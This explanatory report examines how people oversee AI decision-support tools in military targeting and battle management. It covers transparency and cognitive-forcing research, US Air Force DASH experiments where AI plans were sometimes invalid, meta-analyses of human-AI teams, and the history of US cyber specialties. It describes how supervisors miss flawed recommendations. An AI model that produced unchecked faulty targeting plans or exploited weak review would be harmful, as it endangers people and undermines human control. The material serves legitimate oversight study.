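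Observability means each party has access to the relevant parts of the other's status and of the other's information about the task and its surroundings. In the coastal case, the crew needs to see how old the radar report is, and the software needs data showing that the crew has reserved the ship's missiles.

Predictability means that each party can predict the other's actions well enough to rely on them when planning. A crew that reserves the missiles should be able to expect the software to re-rank the weapons without also sending the drone somewhere else.

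Directability means each party can influence what the other does. The crew can change the penalty for delay, and the software can warn the crew that the fighter will need refuelling.

Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as bad as too little. They developed the approach for robots and used it in a DARPA contest in which 26 teams controlled simulated robots. It has not had a comparable test on targeting software, but it is a useful checklist. For example, a stop/go screen might offer very little observability and no directability beyond a veto.

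A NATO working group drew up a similar list of conditions for "meaningful human control". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* summarises them: a person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and alter its behaviour, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An operator with an accept button has freedom of choice but may meet none of the other conditions. The group's conditions are stricter than DiNapoli's, which don't include the ability to intervene.

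The National Academies committee thinks people and AI together will outperform either alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. The committee also defends calling AI a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word will mislead and disappoint users, and prefers terms such as "supertools" that make clear the machine serves the person. The committee replies that armed forces already work with birds and other animals, and that team members needn't have equal authority. It acknowledges that AI systems at the time were far from being good teammates.

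Both sides want a person in charge, so their disagreement has little effect on which controls a screen should have. But Shneiderman has a point about expectations, because people expect a teammate to mention anything important. Some staff at Minab reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old records. Operators need to know which problems their software doesn't check for, whatever the armed force calls it.

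### How much should the software reveal?

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), for deciding what software should show. It has three levels:

1. What the software is doing, including its goals, status and proposed actions.
2. Why it is doing it, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered.
3. What it expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is.

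"Ship's missile" is level 1. Adding "faster than the fighter, with delay costing three points a minute" brings in level 2, and adding "75 per cent chance of destroying the launcher, less if it moves" brings in level 3.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with students who gave orders to several kinds of simulated uncrewed vehicles (UxVs). The software recommended plan A, and the students could accept it or choose plan B. Some displays showed only the plans, some added the software's reasoning, and some also added uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the results. The figures for the simplest display are calculated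 from the improvements the review reports.

| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The students improved at both catching errors and accepting good recommendations, and they didn't take longer or report a higher workload. If the same rates held for software that was right 98 per cent of the time, an operator with the fullest display would catch 16 of the 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, instead of 11. The operator would also reject about 108 good recommendations, instead of about 235.

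These results are impressive, but the reasons on the display were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so students could find the mistake by reading carefully. At Minab the record was out of date, and even an accurate display of the software's reasoning might only have shown the site listed as military.

Other experiments gave mixed results. A follow-up with a similar task also found that people performed best with the most information, but they took longer to decide. In another experiment, people guided a convoy while software called RoboLeader suggested route changes. They followed fewer bad suggestions when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but the benefit disappeared when it also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"). In a second version, where people had information about both routes, the reasons helped little and seemed to worsen the performance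 of people prone to complacency.

The RoboLeader result counts against simply showing the coastal crew the age of its radar report. The researchers thought the time was ambiguous, since people may not have known whether hour-old fog was still there. Software could instead use the report's age to show how far a vehicle might have moved. At 30 kilometres an hour, a vehicle could travel two kilometres in four minutes, so the display could draw a circle with a two-kilometre radius around its last reported position.

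Showing everything would also defeat the purpose of automation. *Delegation and transparency* (Miller, 2014) argues that a machine can't save people mental work if they have to follow everything it does and why. What the software reports should depend on what the person delegated. If the crew has told it to keep six missiles in reserve, it needn't confirm this with every recommendation, but it should raise an alarm when it can't comply.

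### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation can help people find a flaw in a recommendation, but it can also just make the recommendation more persuasive. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), people followed correct AI advice 69.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 74.6 per cent with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Overall performance improved, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

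Longer explanations may make operators overconfident in AI answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses a finding that longer, more elaborate explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. It also cites evidence that explanations can help when they make clear how the model's reasoning differs from the person's.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A good explanation of the launcher label might therefore be a close-up of the vehicle with the launch tube outlined, which an analyst can check in a few seconds. Three paragraphs on why the enemy would put a launcher on a coastal road are much harder to check, and may do more harm than good.

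This helps reconcile the results with those of Mercado and colleagues. An explanation that gives people nothing to check can only change how much they trust the system. The students in the Mercado study could compare the stated reasons with facts on the screen, so the explanations made checking easier.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Designers can also make people think before they accept a recommendation, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to practices in medicine and aviation, such as using checklists and having doctors name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. With AI, the person might have to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's.

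In the *To Trust or to Think* (2021) experiment, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. Cognitive forcing also mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and it doesn't always work. In a study cited by *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, and three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

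In Kahn and colleagues' West Point study, cadets had to make their own judgment before they saw the system's recommendation, and they rarely switched to a wrong answer. Operators might accept wrong recommendations more often if the system shows its recommendation first, as most targeting displays probably would.

Committing first also helps the crew see where to look again, because the operator's answer can be compared with the software's. Suppose the software mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles, an operator working alone mislabels 5 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In every 1,000 vehicles, they will disagree on about 68, and the software will be wrong on 19 of those. If the crew takes a second look at the 68, it has a chance to catch 19 of the software's 20 errors. The operator will have made the same mistake on the other one. In practice more mistakes will overlap, because the operator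 and the software are looking at the same blurry picture.

The main drawback is time. If committing to an answer first adds 20 seconds to a 30-second check, one person can handle only 50 recommendations an hour instead of 84. People may also stick with their first answer when the software is right, so the second look needs to include new evidence, such as another pass by the drone.

### One recommendation on two screens

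The coastal crew could have two different screens. The stop/go screen shows "mobile launcher" and "ship's missile", with buttons to accept or reject. Reading it and deciding takes about eight seconds.

The richer screen first shows the drone's picture, and a crew member chooses "launcher", "other" or "unsure" before seeing the software's label. It then draws the circle showing how far the vehicle could have moved since the last radar report. Next, it shows the two weapons, with a note that the fighter is better if the penalty for delay is less than two points a minute, and a control for changing that penalty. It also shows how many missiles the ship has left and lets the crew reserve them. The times below are rough guesses for a trained crew.

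| Possible error | Visible on the stop/go screen? | Visible on the richer screen? | Seconds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "launcher" is a fuel truck | No | Yes, if the picture is clear | 8 |
| The radar report is four minutes old | No | Yes | 3 |
| The penalty for delay is too high for a parked launcher | No | Yes | 10 |
| The ship needs its missiles for its own defence | No | Yes | 6 |
| A friendly convoy is due, but no sensor has reported it | No | No | 0 |
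| The software has missed a second launcher behind a barn | No | No | 0 |

The richer screen adds 27 seconds, for a total of 35. That doesn't include the time to act on what the crew finds, such as by sending the drone back. A crew member who remembers the convoy could reject the strike on either screen, but only the richer one would let them enter the convoy so the software accounts for it in later recommendations. Neither screen helps with the second launcher, which somebody would have to find by searching.

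The extra time spent checking is often worthwhile. If each minute of delay does lower the score by three points, spending ten seconds checking the penalty loses half a point. If the launcher has parked and a minute of delay loses only one point, the crew gains about five points by switching to the fighter. The check is therefore worthwhile if the penalty is wrong about one time in ten. Noticing the fuel truck matters far more because it may save the driver's life.

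A busy crew can't use the richer screen for every recommendation. At 70 per cent utilisation, one person could handle 315 recommendations an hour on the stop/go screen but only 72 on the richer one. If 300 arrived in an hour, the person could spend 35 seconds on only four of them and eight seconds on each of the rest. The software could suggest which four, such as those where a small change in the penalty would reverse the recommendation, but it would miss wrong recommendations that it rated as highly certain. A commander who wants more than this checked has to add people or give the crew fewer recommendations.

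### When there is no time for either

Suppose a rocket will land 20 seconds after radar detects it, and the defending gun needs five seconds to aim and fire. The operator has 15 seconds, which is enough for the stop/go screen but not the richer one. If the rocket will land in ten seconds, the operator has only five, which is too little to use either screen properly. An on-the-loop system would fire before the operator had finished reading.

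People then have to exercise control in advance. They can restrict the gun to certain directions and heights, limit how many rounds it fires, set the confidence level required to treat an object as a rocket, and make the permission for automatic fire expire after an hour. They can also test the settings on last week's radar recordings and count how often the gun would have fired at something harmless. They could do this with the same controls as the richer screen, but with hours to think instead of seconds. Under the NATO group's conditions, the person who sets these limits may have meaningful control even though the person at the console does not.

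Limits set in advance can also be wrong. A corridor where the gun won't fire protects friendly pilots who stay inside it, but also any enemy who discovers it. Settings can become dangerous when circumstances change, as Patriot's automatic mode did in Iraq. The people who set the limits can require the gun to wait for approval if a friendly aircraft comes near or the link to headquarters fails. But an enemy might jam that link just before firing, so the people setting the limits must also decide beforehand whether, once contact is lost, it is more dangerous for the gun to fire by itself or to wait.

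## Do people decide better with AI decision support?

In most experiments, people perform better with AI help than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. It is harder to say whether this is true of military crews, because the US Air Force's DASH experiments have produced impressive figures about the software but very few about the decisions crews made with it.

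### The map of decisions

The Air Force calls its map of decision points the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. Colonel Jonathan Zall developed it in 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. It divides command and control into 52 choices and lists the information a person needs for each. The DASH experiments deal with battle management, which accounts for 13 of those choices, each leading to the next.

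In the coastal case, the crew first works out what it could do about the vehicle ("perceive actionable entity"), then picks a weapon ("match effectors"). It then adds whatever else the attack needs, such as a tanker for the fighter ("generate battle courses of action"). A course of action is a candidate plan that states which forces do what, when and how.

Dividing the work like this lets engineers build and test a tool for one choice at a time. According to Brown in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, the Air Force wants people to keep the final decisions that involve moral judgment and context. But Zall told DefenseScoop that the tools should run "behind the glass, mostly transparent to them", meaning that crews would hardly notice the tools. Crews that see only the finished options are close to doing stop/go supervision.

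The Air Force tried out the format in September 2024, when eight companies and a military team spent a week on software that generates courses of action. According to Joint Base San Antonio's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024), Colonel Christopher Cannon said the early results "certainly exceeded human ability", but that the team didn't have enough data for a final judgment. His team also considered whether the software ignored good options, a question the published results of the later experiments don't cover.

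### DASH 1 and DASH 2

DASH 1 took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. Four companies and a military team wrote software for the first of the three steps, and American and Canadian battle managers tried it. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) says crews first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software.

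With the software, the crews' average decision time was about a seventh of their time without it. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

Comparing crews with and without the tools is the right approach. But the crews had the tools only in the second phase, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The statement about errors also covers the software's answers, which may differ from the crews' final decisions.

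In DASH 2, held in July 2025, six companies and a military team worked on matching weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and gave 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was again "on par with human performance".

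Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team running the experiments, was more cautious that September. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans weren't completely viable. He gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*: a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. A hurried crew could easily miss this mistake, because nothing else about the plan would look odd.

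Claims about the software's speed vary a lot. By Claude's figures, it answered 120 times as fast as people, or 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said it was sixteen times as fast in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The Air Force has not explained the difference or said how long crews spent checking the software's output.

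The two descriptions of accuracy are compatible, because people also propose plans that don't work. But software with the same error rate as people will produce far more bad plans, because it produces far more plans overall. Ohlund said about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. People with the same error rate who wrote three plans for each of 20 problems would produce 18 bad plans.

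An invalid plan might not matter much if the tool ranked it low, because a crew could ignore it. But a tool that takes no account of cloud could easily rank a plan first even though it fails in cloud. The Air Force hasn't published how often the top recommendation was valid, which would be the most useful figure.

Ohlund also said that fixing one algorithm would have raised that company's figure from about 70 per cent to more than 90. One fault therefore spoiled at least a fifth of the recommendations. Noticing the pattern and getting the fault fixed would have done much more good than rejecting bad recommendations one at a time.

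### DASH 3 and the 97 per cent

DASH 3, in September 2025, covered the third step. Six companies and a military team built software to generate courses of action, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard.

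This striking result compares software with people. It doesn't measure how good the plans were when people used the software, or whether operators caught the 3 per cent that were bad. A crew that approved every plan from the best tool would also have scored 97 per cent.

We also don't know how the other six tools did, and the best of seven tends to look better than it is. If every tool produced valid plans 90 per cent of the time and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one tool scored 97 per cent or higher by luck. Luck can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but a typical tool may have been noticeably worse than the best one.

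In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund gave more reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of background to read, and people forgot or misremembered parts.

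The software received the same documents, but the company with the best tool had first tidied the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. So the 97 per cent partly reflects careful work people did before the test, while the 48 per cent reflects people working in a hurry. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing that preparation as orders changed and stocks ran down.

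The experiment also doesn't show that the tools had got better at handling weather. Henley reports that the simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff manually added effects such as closed airfields. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This suggests that people could improve them. But the Air Force has not published scores for the plans after operators worked on them, so we can't tell whether the plans got better.

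A better test would score the software alone, crews alone, and crews with the software on the same problems. The organisers could also plant faulty plans among the recommendations and count how many the crews caught.

### MASH and the 2026 DASH

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three steps in an experiment called MASH, the first "multi-decision" sprint. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) is the official account. Six companies and a military team took part, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between their tools. Operators looked for weaknesses in the software's logic while developers sat behind them and made changes, so the operators did much more than approve or reject plans.

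Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier the crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it could complete five or six in that time. This is one officer's estimate, and the crew had also had a week of practice. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing but early trends showed a "significant acceleration" in decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The Air Force doesn't appear to have published error rates since.

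Errors matter more when one tool's output is the next tool's input. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time, and later steps can't correct earlier ones, the chain is right only 73 per cent of the time. If each step is right 97 per cent of the time, the chain is right 91 per cent of the time. A person who checks the label before the software picks a weapon could prevent some of these failures.

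The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. The teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led the crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers again compared runs with and without the companies' software and showed participants the measurements in real time.

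Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the research laboratory, said it showed that a well-designed human-machine team can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". That may be right, but the official account includes no figures. The 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people perform in military jobs, collected workload data at DASH 2 and contributed analysis in July 2026. As of early December, no workload scores from any of these events appear to be public.

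Faster software doesn't necessarily make a crew less busy. Sochia's crew may have found each tasking easier, but if they did six an hour instead of one, they could have been working just as hard. They would also have had about ten minutes to check each result.

### What the wider research shows

Researchers outside the military have more often tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in standard deviations, which allows comparison between tests with different scoring systems.

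People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI alone did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen and equally accurate AI for different tasks. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and when they made the final decision with its help, the results were less accurate than the AI's alone. People were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the two together were more accurate than either alone.

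Two medical trials also used AI that performed better than the people. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a more structured system. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed.

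| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, with access to a language model | 74% | About 90% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, with a structured comparison | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |

The structured system seems to have helped much more than simple access, although the trials used different cases and scoring. The clinicians who used it still scored somewhat lower than the AI alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

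These results are relevant to stop/go supervision because in over 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as the coastal crew does. In these, people working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or image, they scored 0.19 above, but this gain came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Writing a military plan probably falls somewhere between choosing and creating.

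Comparing a human-AI team with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI, sets a demanding standard. A commander often won't know which will do better on the next problem. If law or policy requires a human decision, the AI can't work alone anyway, so the team's gain over people alone may be more relevant.

### Has newer AI changed the result?

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. This gave some reason to hope that the losses would disappear as AI improved.

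The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. That gap shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

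AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the overall pattern is the same as in 2024, so the losses were not just a problem with older software.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging for the Air Force's approach of dividing battle management into separate choices, but the analysis can't show that the division of labour caused the improvement. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 health-care studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence.

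*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the most optimistic recent evidence. Its data come from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5 per cent right. GPT-4o, the stronger model, got 71 per cent right alone, and people working with it scored higher than either did alone. Llama-3.1-8B got only 39 per cent right alone but raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself.

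Riedl and Weidmann then analysed an older experiment in which people received advice and an explanation but could not reply. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This suggests that questioning the software helps people catch its errors. But the two experiments used different people, questions and AI, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. Both language models are also far weaker than those available now, and a battle crew may not have time for a conversation.

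The people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. At least 38 per cent of the variation in people's ability to work with AI could not be predicted from how well they worked alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from it, but were no better at solving the problems alone. An armed force that picked its best battle managers to supervise software might therefore miss some of the best supervisors.

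### When does a reviewer improve a stronger machine's output?

A reviewer can turn a bad plan into a good one, or a good plan into a bad one. Let *p* be the share of the software's plans that are valid, *r* the chance that the reviewer repairs a bad plan, and *s* the chance that the reviewer spoils a good one. Review increases the number of valid plans if:

(1 − *p*) × *r* > *p* × *s*

If 70 per cent of the software's plans are valid, the reviewer has to be at least 2.3 times as likely to repair a bad plan as to spoil a good one, or review will leave fewer valid plans than the software produced. The required ratio rises to more than 32 if 97 per cent of the plans are valid.

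Whether review helps depends a lot on what happens after the reviewer rejects a plan. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 per cent of bad plans and 5 per cent of good ones. After rejecting a plan, the reviewer could write a replacement, which we assume is valid 48 per cent of the time, as in DASH 3, or use the software's next plan without reviewing it.

| Share of the software's plans that are valid | Valid plans per 1,000 without review | If the reviewer writes replacements | If the reviewer takes the software's next plan |
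|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 700 | 797 | 858 |
| 97% | 970 | 956 | 992 |

The reviewer makes the better software's results worse by writing replacement plans, because these are much less likely to be valid than the plans they replace. The same reviewer improves the results by asking the software for another plan instead. Asking for another plan helps whenever the reviewer is more likely to reject a bad plan than a good one, however good the software is. People can therefore usefully review software that plans much better than they do, as long as they have some ability to recognise a bad plan.

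The last column assumes that the software's next plan is as likely to be valid as any other. That assumption fails when one fault affects many plans, as in DASH 2. If the software doesn't account for cloud, its next plan may also use an infrared-guided weapon. The reviewer then has to tell the software about the cloud or change the weapon by hand.

It also helps to review only the plans most likely to be wrong. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. When people work on every case independently, accuracy falls to 78 per cent if they trained by following the AI, but rises to about 85 per cent if they trained by working independently. The model then adds a warning that flags 80 per cent of the AI's weak spots and 20 per cent of the cases it handles well. When people work only on the flagged cases, accuracy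 is about 81 per cent for the first group and 87 per cent for the second.

These figures come from a model, not an experiment, but they show why an armed force might want people to keep practising without the software. They also depend on the tool giving good warnings, and a tool that doesn't account for cloud won't flag a plan because of it.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) also found a benefit from choosing what people review. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, they used human assessments from existing reviews to show that asking about three well-chosen aspects out of ten gave predictions as good as asking about all ten. A battle manager might similarly check a plan's weapon, fuel and weather, and leave the arithmetic to the software.

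Faster review isn't necessarily more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found better results when reviewers saw the AI's evidence but not its verdict. The researchers looked at cases where the AI was unsure of its judgment about whether a statement was true. When the AI was right, seeing the evidence it had found raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about the same as without help. Other kinds of help, such as showing the verdict, made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

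Reviewers can also improve a plan without replacing it. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85 per cent of the AI drafts that physicians revised scored 4 or higher, compared with 65 per cent of texts by physicians alone and 53 per cent by AI alone. A battle manager could revise one of Nguyen's "80% solutions" in the same way, keeping the route and the tanker but replacing the infrared-guided weapon with one that works in cloud.

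## How did armed forces turn cyber defence into a profession?

A battle manager who replaces an infrared-guided weapon in a plan is correcting software as a small part of another job. Network defence was once a similar secondary duty in the US Army, done by the soldiers who ran the networks. Between about 2010 and 2018, the American armed forces turned that duty into a set of military specialties, which are formally coded jobs with their own training, posts and career paths. This is the obvious precedent for a dedicated AI operator, although officials and members of Congress still disagree about whether the Pentagon did it the right way.

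### From secondary duty to Cyber Command

In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, programmers from the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying agency, attacked the military's networks and showed how vulnerable they were. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*, the Pentagon set up a task force for network defence the following year. In 2008 intruders got into classified and unclassified networks, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates saw this as a warning (U.S. Cyber Command, 2020). He ordered the creation of Cyber Command on 23 June 2009, and it began work on 21 May 2010.

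Cyber Command directs operations, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps supply its troops. At first, the Army drew its cyber troops from two existing branches. The Signal Corps, which runs communications, handled defence, and Military Intelligence handled attack. In 2009 General Martin Dempsey, then head of Army training, reported on whether to make cyber a separate career and did not recommend doing so.

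The Army changed its mind within four years. *Army Cyber Corps* (Anderson, 2025) gives several reasons. One is that the Signal Corps mainly wanted networks to work, and defending a network can interfere with that. A defender might want to disconnect a server to look for an intruder when everyone else needs it for email. The chain of command was also confused, because the Army's emergency response teams took their priorities from one headquarters and their orders from another.

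Training was also a problem, because by the time soldiers had finished the long courses for advanced cyber work, they had often been at the same base for more than two years, and the Army would move them to another job. Senior generals also thought of cyberspace as somewhere to manoeuvre against an enemy, which neither branch normally did. In February 2013 General Robert Cone, who had succeeded Dempsey as head of Army training, publicly called for a cyber school and career field. The Army established its Cyber Branch on 1 September 2014, the first new branch since Special Forces in 1987.

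Anderson is the Cyber Branch's own historian, so this account of why the Army needed the branch may be sympathetic. But the complaint about moving trained people is well supported, and the Pentagon was still trying to fix the problem in 2026.

### What creating a specialty involves

At first, the Army only added a skill code to the records of soldiers with cyber experience, so that personnel staff could find them. But the soldiers still belonged to their old branches, which could send them to unrelated jobs.

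The Signal Corps then created two specialties for defenders. The first was for warrant officers, technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Eight of them graduated on 29 October 2010 after training in 62 areas of cyber security (Jordan, 2010, *Historic Cyber Defense*). The second, Cyber Network Defender (25D), was for enlisted soldiers.

The Army had to define the job's tasks. *Cyberspace warriors graduate with Army's newest military occupational specialty* (Rivera, 2013) lists monitoring networks for unauthorised activity, setting up firewalls, assessing damage and planning a response. Soldiers in other communications jobs already did some of this work, so the Army revised those specialties and transferred some of their posts. A new specialty therefore takes duties and people from older ones, which gives those who work in the older ones a reason to resist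 it.

The Army also required applicants to be staff sergeants or above, with at least four years of experience in information technology, good test scores and a recommendation from their battalion. These requirements are sensible for a job that involves judging whether something on a network looks wrong, but they rule out most soldiers.

The job then needed a course and a place in the Army's personnel system. The course lasted 14 weeks, and its first 15 students graduated in November 2013. But by the following April, nobody had formally become a cyber network defender, according to *Cyber Network Defender MOS now open to NCOs* (Vergun, 2014). The job's occupational code would not take effect until 1 October 2014, and the Army hadn't decided how many defenders it wanted.

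The wider Cyber Branch also opened before it was ready. The U.S. Army's *Army Cyber branch celebrates 10th anniversary September 1* (2024) reports that staff began developing career paths for soldiers and warrant officers only in the month before the branch opened. The first basic course for its officers started almost a year after the opening. Of the first six officers, five went to a military intelligence brigade and one to the brigade that defends networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Cyber branch offers Soldiers new challenges, opportunities*.

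Armed forces find it difficult to promote technical experts because promotion usually means taking charge of more people, which takes a good programmer away from programming. In *Shaping the Army's Cyber Operations Force*, Conti, Raymond and colleagues (2015) argued that the Army should fill some technical roles by ability, regardless of rank. They also warned against rushing to fill the new cyber branch. The Army selected about 140 officers for the branch in December 2014 and later created separate job codes for people who write cyber tools.

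Specialists also need the authority to act. A graduate of the 14-week course might know that a port on a router should be closed, but the router usually belongs to someone else.

### Four services, four arrangements

The Air Force has separate codes for officers who conduct cyber operations and officers who run communications. It also has enlisted specialists in cyber warfare, but in 2021 it merged several communications jobs into a field called Cyber Defense Operations, which includes people who administer systems and write software as well as people who protect networks. The Army, by contrast, had concluded that maintaining networks and defending them were different jobs.

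The US Air Force defines the job of communications officer in detail. Its description, in a version posted by the 125th Fighter Wing, sets a target for the share of new officers with computing degrees, lists a polygraph test as a possible requirement for keeping the specialty, and gives separate suffixes to network operations, communications on deployment and a technical career track. In 2024 the Air Force prepared to select its first active-duty warrant officers in more than 40 years, to build up technical expertise in cyber and information technology (Cohen, 2024, *Air Force eyes picking first cyber warrant officer cohort this summer*).

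The Marine Corps created a cyber career field in 2018, with a specialty for defenders. The Navy waited longest. Until 2023, it drew many of its cyber personnel from cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. That year it renamed an enlisted job Cyber Warfare Technician and created the job of Maritime Cyber Warfare Officer. As of March 2024, it had not carried out all of the career reforms that outside researchers had recommended, according to *Navy Cyber Personnel* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

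### What a cyber protection team does

Many of the new specialists joined the Cyber Mission Force, which the Pentagon approved in 2012 with a plan for 133 teams. Some teams attack or spy on foreign networks. Cyber protection teams come in to defend military networks that other units run.

C4ISRNet's *A peek inside Army cyber protection teams* (2017) describes a team with two mission elements and a support element. The mission elements are staffed and equipped the same way, so each can go on a separate job. Lieutenant General Paul Nakasone, then head of Army Cyber Command, said the team's core skill was hunting for "someone that does not want to be found". The people who run a network day to day spend more of their time on known weaknesses, such as outdated software.

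Suppose an air base's maintenance network has been sending small amounts of data to an unfamiliar address at three o'clock every morning. The base owns the network, so it decides how much access the visiting team gets. Its staff explain what normal traffic looks like, which might include an automatic nightly report from a supplier's computer. The team then looks for machines sending data without a good reason. If it finds an intruder's program, it can recommend blocking the address, but somebody has to check whether that would also stop the base ordering spare parts. After the job, the team leaves and the base's staff keep monitoring the network.

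This arrangement depends on local defenders doing their share. C4ISRNet's *The Army wants to bolster its local cybersecurity defenders* (2021) reports that network owners had sometimes relied on protection teams for ordinary incidents. Lieutenant General John Morrison, who was in charge of Army networks, said the balance was wrong and wanted owners to handle the broad defence so that the teams could return to hunting particular threats.

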